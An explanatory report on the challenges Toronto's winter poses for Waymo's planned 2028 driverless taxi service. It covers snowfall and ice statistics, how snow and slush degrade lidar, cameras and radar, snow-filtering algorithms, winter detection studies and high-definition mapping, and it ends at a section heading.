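# Toronto winter driving as a test for Waymo's planned 2028 driverless service

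## Waymo's Toronto plan and the winter it must handle

Waymo, a California company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, sells rides in driverless taxis in a number of American cities. On 16 October 2026 it announced plans to expand to Toronto, its first Canadian market, where it hopes to carry its first riders in 2028. Toronto is harder to drive in during January than most of the cities where Waymo built its business. Snow falls downtown on about 41 days in an average year and stays on the ground for more days than that. Temperatures are near freezing for much of the winter, so slush can turn to ice. Human drivers cope by slowing down, guessing where the lanes are and sometimes staying home, but a driverless taxi service has to be engineered to handle these conditions.

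### What Waymo announced

Waymo (2026) told residents to expect its cars within days, with people driving them at first, and by 3 November MobileSyrup's *Waymo cars already appearing on Toronto streets despite worries* (2026) had reported the first sightings. *Waymo to map Toronto ahead of planned 2028 robotaxi launch* (Vorano, 2026) identified the initial cars as electric Jaguar I-Pace SUVs. While a person drives, the sensors record the street, and Waymo uses the recordings to build a high-definition map. This is a stored model of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals, detailed enough for the software to compare with what the sensors pick up later.

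The next stage is supervised autonomous driving, in which the software drives and a trained person, whom Waymo calls an autonomous specialist, sits behind the wheel ready to take over. Waymo describes this as a validation period in which the Waymo Driver (its name for the sensors and software together) adapts to local driving conditions. The last stage is a driverless service with paying riders. Waymo calls 2028 a goal for that service, and it has Ontario's permission only to take part in a provincial testing program.

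Element Fleet Management, a Toronto company that manages vehicle fleets for other businesses, will handle maintenance, customer service and other support, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Waymo to launch robotaxis in Toronto* (2026), a Canadian Press story. Waymo says there will be hundreds of jobs over time, some of them in validation driving. Winter adds work such as scraping ice off sensors and digging out cars, and Waymo has not said how it and Element will divide that work.

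Waymo's announcement leaves out three details that matter for winter. Waymo set no standard the cars must meet in snow, such as a distance to cover, a limit on how often a specialist may have to take over, or a comparison with human drivers on the same slippery roads. It gave no date for taking the specialist out of the car. It also did not define the service area, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the first riders will get a few well-ploughed downtown blocks or the whole city, with its expressways, ravine hills and suburban side streets.

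Waymo's announcement referred to its "all-weather Driver", a phrase from the company's blog post a year earlier, *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). In that post, Waymo listed rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures as conditions it could already handle, but said it was still working towards snow. Its Toronto page also describes a system that it is "building" for diverse weather. The name therefore began as an ambition, and evidence from snowy roads is needed to show whether it now fits. Hughes (2026), in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?*, reported experts' view that the winter problems are not insurmountable but will take more training data and time.

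### How the car drives

To drive, a Waymo car repeats a loop of six tasks many times a second. Suppose a cyclist swings out around a parked van on Queen Street.

The car must first sense its surroundings. Lidar units fire laser pulses and time the reflections to measure the distance to whatever surface the pulses hit. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching. Cameras capture colour and fine detail, such as which lamp of a traffic light is lit. Waymo says the sensors together have a range of up to 300 metres.

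Next the software locates the car within its lane by matching the shapes detected by the sensors against the stored map, a step engineers call localization. Ordinary satellite positioning cannot do this reliably between tall buildings. The software then recognizes clusters of points and pixels as objects, such as a cyclist or a van, and the flat area beneath them as road. For everything that might move, it predicts several likely paths over the next few seconds. For example, the cyclist will probably shift a metre to the left, but may shift further. The software plans a path and speed that leave room for those possibilities, then converts the plan into a steering angle and an amount of braking or motor power. If this loop runs ten times a second, a car moving at 50 km/h travels about a metre and a half between runs.

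In current systems, neural networks do several of these jobs together, so the jobs are less distinct in the software than on paper. Treating them as separate steps still helps trace a fault, because an error in one step affects the later ones. If the recognition step labels a snowbank as a parked car about to pull out, the planner may keep the taxi waiting behind it needlessly, and a better planner would not fix that.

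How much a human must supervise the driving depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering society, defines six levels in its standard J3016. In a Level 2 car, the system steers and controls speed while a person supervises the whole time. Level 3 lets the person look away, but they must take over when the system alerts them. Waymo's driverless service is Level 4, which removes that duty. The system does all the driving within stated conditions. If a part fails or the conditions change, it must bring the car to a safe state, typically a stop out of the way of traffic, without help from anyone inside. A Level 5 system would do the same without being limited to stated conditions.

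Those conditions make up the operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds, hours, weather and road surfaces in which the system is meant to drive. A domain might cover all streets inside a boundary, day and night, in rain and light snow, but not in freezing rain. The SAE level doesn't indicate how broad the domain is, so a car that pulls over whenever it starts to snow still counts as Level 4 if it does so safely.

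Waymo could meet its 2028 goal even if it left snow out of the service's operating domain and took its first Toronto riders in July. A service that people can rely on all year would be much harder to provide. Its domain would have to include most of a Toronto winter, and the cars would need a dependable way to get off the road when the weather goes beyond that domain, which can happen in the middle of a trip.

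### Toronto's winter in figures

Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Canadian Climate Normals* lists thirty-year weather averages for places across the country. From 1991 to 2020, an average of 121.5 cm of snow fell each year at the downtown Toronto station and 114.5 cm at Pearson International Airport, just past the city's western edge. January is the snowiest month, averaging 37.2 cm downtown. At least 0.2 cm of snow falls on an average of 40.9 days a year downtown and 44.7 at the airport.

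Snowfall in individual winters can differ greatly from the average. Downtown received 209.7 cm of snow in 2007–08 but only 41.8 cm in 2011–12. Only two full winters fall between the announcement and the end of 2028, and human drivers may operate Waymo's cars for part of the first. If either winter is mild, Waymo will have little chance to test its software in snow.

Snow also stays on the ground after it falls. Current Results' *Toronto Snowfall Totals & Accumulation Averages* uses federal averages for 1981 to 2010 and lists about 65 days a year with at least 1 cm of snow on the ground, 43 with at least 5 cm and 24.5 with at least 10 cm. Weather stations measure those depths on undisturbed ground. Salt and ploughs clear main roads much sooner, but the ploughed snow usually stays at the edge of the road for a while.

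Deep cold is less common in Toronto than visitors might expect. An average January day downtown has a low of −6.7 °C and a high of −0.3 °C. *Toronto’s Current and Future Climate* (2024), a Toronto and Region Conservation Authority study for the city, reports two or three days a year below −20 °C in recent decades, after a long decline. It puts the typical frost-free season of the 1980s at 230 days. That leaves a colder season of about 135 days, not all of which freeze. This season has probably shortened since then, as December was 1.4 °C warmer in 1991–2020 than in 1961–1990.

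Temperatures around zero are worse for drivers than colder ones, because meltwater that crosses the road in the afternoon is ice by the evening. In *Near-0 °C surface temperature and precipitation type patterns across Canada*, Stewart, Theriault and colleagues examined hourly readings from 92 weather stations for 1981 to 2011 to find periods between −2 and 2 °C. That is the most common temperature band in Toronto, although the city had 27 fewer near-zero days a year by the end of the period than at the start, one of only two significant changes in the country. Climatologists count a freeze-thaw day when the low is at or below zero and the high is at or above it. The average day in downtown Toronto meets that definition in December, February and March, and the February average runs from −6.0 to 0.6 °C.

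Freezing rain turns to ice on contact with a cold surface. Atlantic Canada gets the most in the country, at 36 to 42 hours a year in near-zero temperatures, and there is a smaller peak of 20 to 24 hours around Montreal. Toronto lies outside both areas, but freezing rain comes in a few bad episodes, so averages are a poor guide to it. In December 2013, one storm brought the city more than 40 hours of freezing rain, about as much as the worst-hit Atlantic stations get in an average year. It damaged about two million trees and cut power to roughly 416,000 homes and businesses. A taxi driving in that storm would have encountered fallen branches and dead traffic lights as well as ice.

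### The storm of January 2026

On Sunday 25 January 2026, Environment Canada measured 46 cm of snow at Pearson, the airport's highest daily total on record, CKOM reported. January's total reached 88.2 cm, the most in any month since records began there in 1937. More snow fell closer to the lake, with 56 cm at Billy Bishop Airport on the harbour (Global News, 2026) and, by a later figure, 61 cm downtown. Moisture from Lake Ontario made much of the difference; without it, the city might have had only 15 to 20 cm, according to CP24 (2026). A single reading for "Toronto" can therefore be quite wrong for a car on the waterfront, and a company that uses forecasts to decide when to pull its taxis in would need more local ones.

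More than 600 ploughs went out. Crews push the snow aside before hauling it away, and they clear expressways and main roads before local streets. City manager Paul Johnson expected clearing the snow all the way to the kerb to take a couple of days, CHCH reported. Mayor Olivia Chow warned that narrow residential streets would take longer, according to the Lethbridge Herald's *Cleanup will take ‘days’ after record-breaking Toronto snowstorm, city officials say* (2026).

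Narrow streets in Toronto can stay at half their normal width for weeks after the main roads open. After two January storms brought about 90 cm of snow, the City of Toronto (2026) kept its storm declarations in force until 5 p.m. on 10 February, sixteen days after the snow fell. Crews hauled away nearly 240,000 tonnes in that time, and they were still removing snow from narrow streets, sidewalks and bike lanes when the declarations ended. With that much snow, this is close to the worst case.

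Taxi trips begin and end at people's doors, many of them on side streets where cars park along one side. After a big storm, the parked cars sit in snow up to their bumpers, further from the kerb than usual, and two-way traffic shares one rutted lane. When two vehicles meet, one has to back up. Seek Your Sounds' *'Hectic': Toronto struggles through massive snow cleanup* (2026) described drivers spinning their tires and shovelling themselves out of the snow.

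On main roads, a plough leaves a long ridge of snow beside the lane it has cleared. The ridge can cover the kerb lane, block driveways, and hide pedestrians about to step out at corners. Streetcar rails are smooth steel set into the pavement, slippery when wet and more so under a thin layer of ice. Streetcars cannot steer around badly parked cars, which is one reason the city bans parking on streetcar routes and its other major snow routes during a declared storm. At many stops, passengers cross a lane of traffic to board, and after a storm they may also have to climb over the snow ridge.

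Parking rules also change when the city clears snow. It puts temporary orange no-parking signs in the snowbanks, and crews clear the street within 24 to 48 hours. A car left there may be ticketed $100 or towed. A map made in October won't include those signs, so a driverless taxi has to read them on the spot when looking for a place to let someone out.

### Falling snow, lying snow, ice and cold

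Winter driving poses at least four separate problems for an automated car, and they affect different parts of its driving loop.

Falling snow obscures the sensors' view of the street, and some of it sticks to the sensor covers. Seek Your Sounds (2026) reported that heavy and blowing snow produced long stretches of near-zero visibility during the January storm. Conditions that bad are rare, but some snow falls on roughly one winter day in three.

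Snow on the ground can still make driving difficult for the car after the sky clears, even though the sensors may work perfectly. It covers lane markings, rounds off kerbs, buries hydrants and forms large, solid banks that were not there when Waymo made the map. This makes it harder for the car to locate itself and recognise things around it, and leaves it less road to drive on. These conditions can last for weeks after the snow stops falling, so a test that counted only hours of snowfall would miss most of them.

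Ice makes planning and control difficult. A thin film of it can look like wet asphalt, and the sensors may show the road clearly even though the tires have almost no grip. Changing Lanes' *Automated Driving in Winter Conditions*, which features an interview with Steven Waslander, head of a University of Toronto research program on driving in severe weather, notes that slippery roads drastically shorten the time available to correct a mistake. Ice is probably the most common of the four hazards because Toronto's temperature is so often near zero, and it can form without snowfall, such as on a clear night after a thaw.

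Cold mostly affects the car and the business that runs it. An electric car loses range when its battery is cold and its cabin needs heating, so it spends more of the day charging. This happens across the whole fleet at once on an ordinary January day, not only on the two or three nights below −20 °C.

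## What snow, ice and dirt do to lidar, cameras and radar

Falling snow interferes with a Waymo car's sensors, and so do the slush, ice and road salt that build up on the sensor covers. The covers can keep getting dirty after the snow stops, for as long as the roads stay wet and salty, which in Toronto is much of the winter. Lidar, cameras and radar work at different wavelengths, so snow and dirt affect some more than others. Waymo's case for driving in snow depends on that difference, because a sensor that still works can partly make up for one that doesn't.

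### Lidar

Lidar pulses are near-infrared light, usually at a wavelength of 905 or 1,550 nanometres. Each echo becomes a point at a measured distance and direction, and a full sweep produces a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud. Falling snow weakens the echoes from other objects and adds echoes from the snowflakes.

For a target wider than the beam, the power that comes back is proportional to

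ρ × exp(−2αR) / R²

Here ρ is the target's reflectivity, R is its distance in metres, and α is the extinction coefficient, roughly the share of the light that snow removes in each metre. Dividing by R² accounts for light spreading out after it bounces off the target, so a car twice as far away returns a quarter as much light even on a clear day. The exponential term accounts for the weather, and it contains a 2 because the pulse weakens on the way out and again on the way back, as *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021) explains.

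If snow removes 1% of the light per metre, α is 0.01. By a common rule of thumb, this corresponds to a visibility of 300 to 400 metres, which is heavy snow. For a target at 100 metres, the sensor receives exp(−2), or about 13.5%, of its clear-air signal. It receives 37% at 50 metres and less than 2% at 200 metres.

A lidar that can detect an object up to 200 metres away in clear air would detect it only up to about 85 metres away in this snow. A more powerful sensor would help only modestly, since a clear-air range of 500 metres would shrink to about 133. A car travelling at 50 km/h takes about six seconds to cover 85 metres, so the lost range matters less on a downtown street than on an expressway. Dark objects disappear at shorter distances than pale ones because they reflect less light.

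Road tests have found smaller losses than this calculation gives. *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle’s LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation* cites an experiment in which detection distance fell by 25% in fog and snowfall, although the experimenters had no accurate record of how much snow was falling.

The formula also averages over many pulses, while a real pulse either hits a flake or misses it. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) therefore models flakes individually, as small opaque spheres scattered around the sensor. Each flake in the beam blocks part of the light and sends back an echo. In their model, the lidar keeps only the strongest echo from each pulse, which can come from a flake instead of the solid object.

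A snowflake five metres away that blocks just 1% of the beam returns about four times as much light as an equally reflective car at 100 metres. The car is 20 times further away, and distance alone makes its echo 400 times weaker. If the lidar keeps only the stronger echo, it records a point in mid-air and nothing where the car is. Losing one pulse hardly matters for a nearby car, which returns hundreds of them, but a pedestrian 80 metres away may return only a handful. Some lidars record two or three echoes per pulse, so they can keep the car's echo as well as the flake's. This works less well when the flake is just in front of the car, because the echo of a typical 10-nanosecond pulse is about three metres long and the two echoes can merge.

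These false points gather close to the vehicle. Rain and snow particles return detectable echoes only out to 10 or 20 metres, according to *IDSOR* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026), and the curve fitted there to simulated rain and snow has an average distance of about five metres. In recordings from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) attributed 9% of the points to falling snow on average, and 28% in the worst scan. Software that treated those points as solid would brake for nonexistent obstacles just ahead of the vehicle.

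The effect of bad weather also depends on the lidar model. Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, left three lidars running beside a German airfield for six months. In fog, one recorded almost no false points, while another began to record them once visibility fell below 2,500 metres. Waymo designs its own lidars and its posts contain no comparable measurements, so results from other companies' sensors are only a rough guide to what a Waymo car would record in a Toronto storm.

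Meltwater causes the opposite error, making points go missing from the lidar scan. A wet road acts partly like a mirror and reflects the laser pulse onward instead of back to the car, leaving gaps where the asphalt is intact. Hahner and colleagues found that wetness was the main reason for missing road points in the driving data they used.

Fog weakens lidar more than falling snow does, according to *The Perception System of Intelligent Ground Vehicles in All Weather Conditions*, a review of published research. Waymo already carries riders through San Francisco's fog, which is some reason to think it can handle falling snow. However, driving in fog does not test how it copes with slush on the sensor covers, which can build up in winter.

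### Filtering snow out of a lidar scan

Snowflakes usually produce more isolated lidar points and dimmer echoes than solid objects do. Early filters used only the isolation to identify snow. One well-known example, dynamic radius outlier removal (DROR), deletes any point that has too few neighbours within a certain radius. The radius grows with distance because lidar beams fan out, which leaves wide gaps between points even on a distant solid wall. Charron, Phillips and Waslander published DROR in 2018. Waslander is a Toronto researcher who studies driving in severe weather.

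Yan and Bengtsson's filter, IDSOR, also takes brightness into account. It works through a scan as follows.

1. For each point, find its nearest neighbours and average the distances to them. Call this average d.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of d over the whole scan. Set a general limit, T, at the mean plus a chosen multiple of the standard deviation.
3. Give each point a weight, w, between 0 and 1, according to how common snow echoes are at its distance. In heavy snow, w is close to 1 a few metres from the car and close to 0 beyond about 20 metres.
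4. Give each point a dimness score, h, which is 0 for the brightest point in the scan and 1 for a point that returned almost no light.
5. Calculate the point's own limit, s × T × (1 − w × h), where s is a setting that makes the filter stricter or more lenient. Keep the point if d is below that limit, and delete it if not.

If s × T is 60 cm, a dim flake four metres away, with w at 0.8 and h at 0.95, gets a limit of about 14 cm. Its neighbours are 30 cm away on average, so the filter deletes it. A brighter point on a parked car at the same distance gets a higher limit, and its neighbours are a couple of centimetres away, so the filter keeps it.

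Far from the car, w drops to almost zero and the limit returns to 60 cm for both bright and dim points. This protects distant objects that return little light, but not thin ones. If a lidar's beams are half a degree apart vertically, the points they leave on an upright post 80 metres away are 70 cm apart, with no neighbours to either side, so the filter would treat the post as snow.

On a snowy recording of 170,882 labelled points, the IDSOR filter removed 93% of the snow points, and 91% of the points it deleted were snow. DROR scored 87% on both measures. A third filter, DDIOR, removed 97% of the snow, but more than half of the points it deleted were part of the real scene. The comparison is a little unfair to DDIOR, since Yan and Bengtsson ran it at its published settings and tuned the others. Even so, it illustrates the trade-off, since a filter can always catch more snow by deleting more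 of the street.

Safety depends on which real points a filter removes. Yan and Bengtsson also added simulated heavy rain to a scan of a Swedish railway crossing. An older filter, DSOR, kept the vehicle and three pedestrians but erased the signal towers completely. The equivalent loss on a Toronto street might be a sign post or a bicycle chained to a railing.

Newer filters use neural networks. In *LIORNet*, Park and Shim (2026) trained one on snow labels produced by a program rather than by hand. The program labels a point as snow only if it is dim and has almost no reflectivity. It then removes the label from any point on the edge of a solid shape or inside a dense cluster, which reduces the risk of teaching the network to delete real objects. Park and Shim report better accuracy and speed than existing filters, though learned filters have tended to run more slowly than rule-based ones and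 to do less well on unfamiliar sensors.

Filters cannot recover an object if its echoes never reached the car. They also handle only snow in the air, and IDSOR's designers state that it does not yet handle settled snow.

### Cameras

Cameras depend on light from the sun, street lamps and headlights, and only they record colour.

Falling snow scatters stray light into the camera lens, which makes dark objects look paler and reduces the contrast between an object and its background. The standard formula for the remaining contrast is exp(−αR), without lidar's factor of 2, because the light crosses the snow only once. In the heavy snow of the earlier example, an object at 100 metres keeps 37% of its contrast. By this formula, the loss is smaller than lidar's, but flakes close to the lens also leave streaks across the image, and at night the car's headlights turn them into a bright haze.

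Snow on the ground also reduces contrast. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, warns that snow makes parked cars, trees and even pedestrians harder for a car's system to recognize. A snow-covered hatchback beside a snowbank, for example, has no clear outline or colour of its own. Camera-based detectors get worse as snow covers more of an object. For that reason, *CF-YOLO* (2022), which introduced a collection of 2,100 photographs of snowy scenes, mostly streets and traffic, graded them from easy to particularly difficult by how much of each object the snow hid.

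Bright winter days also cause problems for cameras. In late December, the noon sun in Toronto is only about 23 degrees above the horizon, and for much of the day it can shine almost straight along the street into a camera. Fresh snow reflects most of the light that hits it, and wet pavement reflects headlights and traffic signals. Waymo's *What's in the forecast* lists reflections from wet roads among the ways weather can affect an automated car. Strong glare can turn part of an image completely white, and software cannot recover the lost detail.

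A blob of slush on a camera's cover is so close to the lens that it is far out of focus, so it blurs a wide patch of the image instead of hiding one small spot. Salt spray from a truck dries to a whitish film that scatters sunlight across the image. This can happen on a clear afternoon two days after a storm, when a weather report would give no reason for concern.

### Radar

Car radar sends out radio waves at 76 to 81 gigahertz, with wavelengths of 3.7 to 3.94 millimetres, according to *Car Bumper Effects in ADAS Sensors at Automotive Radar Frequencies*. The change in the returning signal's frequency gives an object's speed.

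Radar waves get through snow better than lidar light mainly because they are thousands of times longer. A flake a few millimetres wide is far wider than the wavelength of lidar light, so it blocks and scatters the light. The same flake is about one radar wavelength across, and dry snow, a mixture of ice and air, absorbs very little of the radar's energy.

*A 94 GHz Millimeter-Wave Radar System for Remote Vehicle Height Measurement* (2026) gives a loss of about 3 decibels per kilometre in moderate rain, at a frequency slightly above the automotive band. At that rate, 87% of the signal would survive the 200-metre round trip to a target 100 metres away, compared with 13.5% in the heavy snow of the lidar example. The comparison is rough because one figure is for rain and the other for snow, but the gap is very large.

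Snow still affects radar, though. *Research on a Simulation Method of the Millimeter Wave Radar Virtual Test* notes that snowflakes scatter some of the signal because they are similar in size to its wavelength, and the many small echoes add up to background clutter. In heavy precipitation, that clutter can cause a false alarm or hide a weak target.

Radar's long wavelength also limits the detail it can capture. The narrowest beam an antenna can form is generally about the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For an antenna 10 cm wide, that is a little over two degrees, or nearly four metres at a distance of 100 metres. A lidar with measurements 0.2 degrees apart would place a point every 35 cm at that distance. Imaging radars such as Waymo's combine many small antennas to achieve finer resolution than this rule suggests, but radar images are still sparse. *ESAFusion* (2026) attributes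 the limited accuracy of systems that use radar alone or radar with cameras partly to this sparseness.

Radar's lack of detail affects pedestrians most. *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) found that radar produced more false detections than a camera, and that the strong reflection from a vehicle close to the radar could hide the weak one from a pedestrian. Radar alone may therefore fail to distinguish someone stepping out between two parked cars from the cars themselves.

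Radar can lose its advantage in snowy air when wet snow sticks to its cover, because liquid water absorbs radio waves strongly. *Low Cost and Compact FMCW 24 GHz Radar Applications for Snowpack* calculated that radar could penetrate two metres of dry snow but only 5 cm once about 0.5% of the snow's volume was liquid water. That radar works at a lower frequency than a car's, so the exact depths don't apply to cars, but wet snow, a routine problem in Toronto, would also block a car's radar more than dry snow would.

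*Microwave-transparent metallic metamaterials for autonomous driving safety* describes how a thin layer of frost or ice on a radar's cover reflects and scatters the signal in both directions. A heater could melt the ice, but a good heater needs a lot of metal, which blocks radar, so the researchers made a finely patterned metal layer designed to let the radar frequency through. *Effects of Dust and Moisture Surface Contaminants on Automotive Radar Sensor Frequencies* describes laboratory tests in which moisture and dust on a plastic plate weakened the signal. The team worked at room temperature and did not test slush.

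### How far recognition falls in snow

These effects matter for safety in the next step, when software identifies clusters of points as cars or people. Researchers usually score that step by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. It rises when the software finds more of the real objects and falls when it reports objects that aren't there. A score of 70 doesn't mean the software missed 30% of the cars, and scores from tests with different rules aren't comparable.

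Researchers at the universities of Waterloo and Toronto fitted a Lincoln sedan with eight cameras and a 32-beam lidar to record winter driving. *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) describes 75 short drives around Waterloo, about 100 km west of Toronto, on three days in March 2018 and February 2019. Snow covered the road in 57 of them. The team published 7,000 labelled lidar scans when other public datasets had hardly any snow. The dataset, known as CADC, has no radar data, however, and it originally had no clear-weather drives for comparison.

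The Waterloo group filled the second gap last year with *How Hard is Snow?* (Tang, Sedwards and colleagues, 2025), which used previously unused recordings that the same car had made on clear days in 2018. They matched each snowy drive to a clear one, on the same road where possible, so that snow would be the main difference. They then trained the same car-detecting software on different mixtures of the data and tested each version in both kinds of weather. They also trained some versions on extra scans labelled by another model.

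| Training data | Score in clear weather | Score in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Clear drives | 73.5 | 64.2 |
| Snowy drives | 69.2 | 67.4 |
| Clear drives, with extra scans | 74.5 | 67.9 |
| Snowy drives, with extra scans | 73.1 | 70.8 |

Software trained only in clear weather lost about nine points in snow. Training on snowy drives recovered about three of them, so part of the loss came from unfamiliarity with snow. Much of the rest probably came from information missing from the scans, which training cannot restore. The extra scans narrowed the gap between the best clear-weather score and the best snow score in the table to less than four points. That is encouraging for a company with Waymo's resources, and it fits the view of the experts Hughes interviewed that the winter problems call for more data and time. However, 21 of the 74 snowy drives had no close match, and these tests covered only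 cars.

Yang and Bos reached what looks like the opposite result this October. They ran five detectors, all trained in clear weather, on 4,100 labelled views from northern Michigan and found that scores rose as the snow got heavier. They found the same trend in CADC with detectors they had adapted to its lidar. Cars in heavier snow had more lidar points on them. Yang and Bos think a coating of snow makes a car bulkier and less shiny. Shiny paint can deflect a pulse away from the sensor, while snow scatters it in all directions, including back to the sensor.

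The two results are compatible because Tang and colleagues compared snow with clear weather, while Yang and Bos mostly compared heavy snow with lighter snow. Flakes in the air were still harmful in the Michigan data, where filtering them out raised the scores by 6.7% on average, but filtering made almost no difference in CADC. In Waymo's testing, a good average score in a storm might come from a street full of parked, snow-covered cars, which lidar detects easily. A person who has just walked out of a shop isn't covered in snow, and Yang and Bos left pedestrians for future work.

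The figures for pedestrians are much less clear. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) trained detectors on KITTI, a widely used clear-weather collection from Germany, then tested them on CADC's snow. Across four sets of results, pedestrian scores were between 11 and 21. Training on CADC itself raised them to between 42 and 50. Car scores rose similarly, from 7–18 to 48–57.

Those gaps are far larger than the nine points in the Waterloo experiment, but the German recordings also came from a different lidar on different streets, so snow probably explains only part of them. A fair test for pedestrians would use the same sensor on the same streets in both kinds of weather, as the Waterloo group did for cars, but none of these studies includes one.

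*DinoRADE* (2026) supports radar's reputation for reliability in bad weather. On the K-Radar dataset, methods based on lidar and cameras did well in ordinary weather and much worse in bad weather, while radar-only methods stayed fairly steady. Results were again weakest for pedestrians, because they were scarce in the training data and absent from the recordings made in rain.

These results come from research vehicles, some with sensors from 2018, and Waymo's equipment is almost certainly better. Waymo's posts about winter driving don't include scores for recognizing cars or pedestrians in snow.

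### Waymo's sixth-generation sensors

The system Waymo is preparing for snow has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of microphones. When Waymo (2024) introduced it, the company put the sensors' combined range at up to 500 metres, compared with about three football fields for the previous generation. According to Electrek, the older system had 29 cameras and five lidars, and the new one uses 42% fewer sensors overall. Waymo says that better sensors in better positions preserve the overlap between them. But if fewer cameras cover the same surroundings, one blocked lens can remove a larger share of the view.

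In February, Waymo (2026) announced that the new system would begin driving without anyone behind the wheel, starting on a vehicle called the Ojai. It said the 17-megapixel cameras could capture detail in deep shadow with headlights shining straight at them. Short-range lidars cover the same areas as the cameras and add exact distances, which helps with cyclists and opening car doors. Waymo also says it changed the lidars to get through bad weather and heavy road spray, and updated the radars' software to work better in rain or snow.

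Waymo brought Jaguar I-Paces to Toronto this autumn, and that model usually carries its fifth-generation system. If these cars do too, their performance in slush this winter will show little about how well the newer covers, heaters and lenses work.

Waymo's taxis spend long periods outdoors with nobody there to scrape them, but the company has described its cleaning equipment only in general terms. According to Waymo's *A fog blog* (2021), the fifth generation used water-repellent films, bodywork that guided air around the sensors, puffs of air and wipers. In 2024, Waymo said the sixth generation had added protection for each sensor and that it could adjust the cleaning for cars in colder places. In October 2025, it said heating elements and automatic cleaning would keep the sensors clear enough that a car would not have to pull over.

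Blown air can clear dry flakes from a sensor but may not move slush that has begun to freeze. A wiper can smear salt if there is no washer fluid, and the fluid can freeze or run out. Heat melts ice, but in moving air the water can freeze again at the edge of the heated area. Waymo may well have solved these problems, but it doesn't say in its posts how quickly a sensor clears, how much ice the heaters can melt, or how long a car can drive through slush before it needs servicing.

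### When all three sensors get worse together

*RAF* (2026) reports that adding lidar to one system based on a camera and radar raised its score from 41.5 to 66.4, and the benefit held up in bad weather. So lidar is worth having in snow even though snow degrades it. Adding a camera to lidar and radar helped in normal weather but sometimes made the results worse in bad weather, because the software took in a blurred image along with the good data. The researchers' remedy was to give each sensor less influence when its data looked unreliable.

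Waymo claims that lidar and radar provide "the necessary redundancy" where a camera's view is limited. That is plausible for detecting objects in the road, but less convincing for tasks that need colour or small text, as neither lidar nor radar can detect whether a traffic light is red. If snow blocks every camera with a view of the signal, the car has to infer the colour from other traffic or stop and wait.

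Backup sensors also protect a car best when they fail at different times. If each of three sensors independently misses a pedestrian 5% of the time, all three will miss the same person about once in 8,000 cases. If slush covers all three for 1% of the driving time, and each then independently misses half the pedestrians, all three will miss the same person in one case out of eight during those periods, or about one in 800 overall. In this invented example, a brief shared problem can cause ten times as many complete misses as the sensors' ordinary errors.

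The next table is a judgement, based on the physics and the studies above, about which winter conditions could cause a shared problem.

| Condition | Lidar | Cameras | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry snow falling, clean covers | Shorter range, false points | Less contrast, streaks | Slightly affected |
| Low sun on clean snow | Usually little affected | Glare | Unaffected |
| Dried salt on the covers | Weaker signal | Haze, worse in sunlight | Probably a small loss |
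| Wet snow falling and sticking | Weaker signal and false points | Blurred or blocked | Possibly severe loss |
| Freezing rain | Ice on the cover | Ice on the cover | Ice and water on the cover |
| Pedestrian behind a high snowbank | Hidden | Hidden | Probably hidden |

Waymo's argument is strongest for dry, powdery snow on a cold day, which is also the snow that looks most impressive in a video. In these conditions, radar still detects distant vehicles, lidar gives good detail at close range, and the cameras still read nearby signals.

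Wet snow at around zero degrees is much tougher on the sensors. It fills the air, sticks to the sensor covers and contains liquid water, which weakens radar. Freezing rain could be as bad or worse, although Toronto gets it less often. Spray from a truck ploughing through slush could briefly have a similar effect, even in clear weather. In these conditions, the sensors depend on their heaters and cleaners. If those can't keep the covers clear, switching to another type of sensor may not help.

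Little published research covers falling snow and dirty sensors together. Linnhoff and colleagues built a roof over their lidars to keep rain and snow off the covers, so that they could measure only the effect of rain and snow in the air. In the radar laboratory tests, the cover was dirty but there was no storm. Neither setup reproduces half an hour on a slushy Toronto expressway, where every sensor gets dirtier as the snow falls.

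A snowbank can block lidar, cameras and radar at once, even when all the sensors are clean and working properly. Light cannot pass through the bank, and radar waves won't get far if the snow is damp. A roof sensor can see over a low ridge, but a small child at a corner may stay hidden until stepping into the road. Better sensors offer little help there, so the car has to allow for people it cannot detect.

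The car also has to detect when its sensors are impaired. An empty patch in a lidar scan may be open road, wet pavement that reflected the light away, or a lump of ice on the sensor's cover. Comparing sensors can expose the fault if one of them still detects something in that direction. If wet snow has weakened all of them, they may all show an empty road, so the car needs a separate check on each cover, such as a test for reflections from the ice itself. The most useful evidence from Waymo would be how often wet snow blocks two or more types of sensor on the same side of the car, how quickly the car detects the problem, and how long the cleaning system takes to restore the sensors.

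## The street map and what the mapping phase must show

A high-definition map can make up for some of what a car's sensors miss in winter. If wet snow covers a stop sign or hides the lane lines, the map still shows where they are. But it shows the street as it was when Waymo recorded it, so it becomes inaccurate if a night of snow narrows or closes a lane.

### What the map stores

A high-definition map usually combines a three-dimensional record of fixed surfaces, such as walls, poles and kerbs, with labels that describe the road and its rules. The car matches its scans to the surfaces to find its position, and the labels help it plan. Waymo (2020) lists lanes, merges, crosswalks, signs, signals and speed limits among the features in its maps.

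Some map entries reflect local law. In San Francisco, Waymo mapped the "safety zones" where a car may not pass a stopped bus at more than 10 miles an hour. Toronto's closest equivalent is the rule that drivers must stop behind a streetcar while passengers get on and off. Maps of parking lots can also include a second route in case something blocks the first, and places to stop where there is no sign, according to Verger's *How Waymo is teaching self-driving cars to deal with the chaos*.

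After the manual drives have recorded a street's shape, Waymo adds the labels and tests the map before sending it to the fleet. Unusual scenes from these drives also become training data. In Los Angeles, for example, Waymo's mapping cars came across hundreds of shop mannequins on the sidewalk, which software could mistake for pedestrians.

Waymo could afford to store both a bare and a snowy map of each street. One University of Toronto lidar map takes up 86.4 megabytes per kilometre, so at that rate 5,000 km of streets would need about 430 gigabytes. Waymo's maps are probably larger, but storing both versions would still cost far less than driving the streets again in snow and checking the results.

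### How the car finds its position

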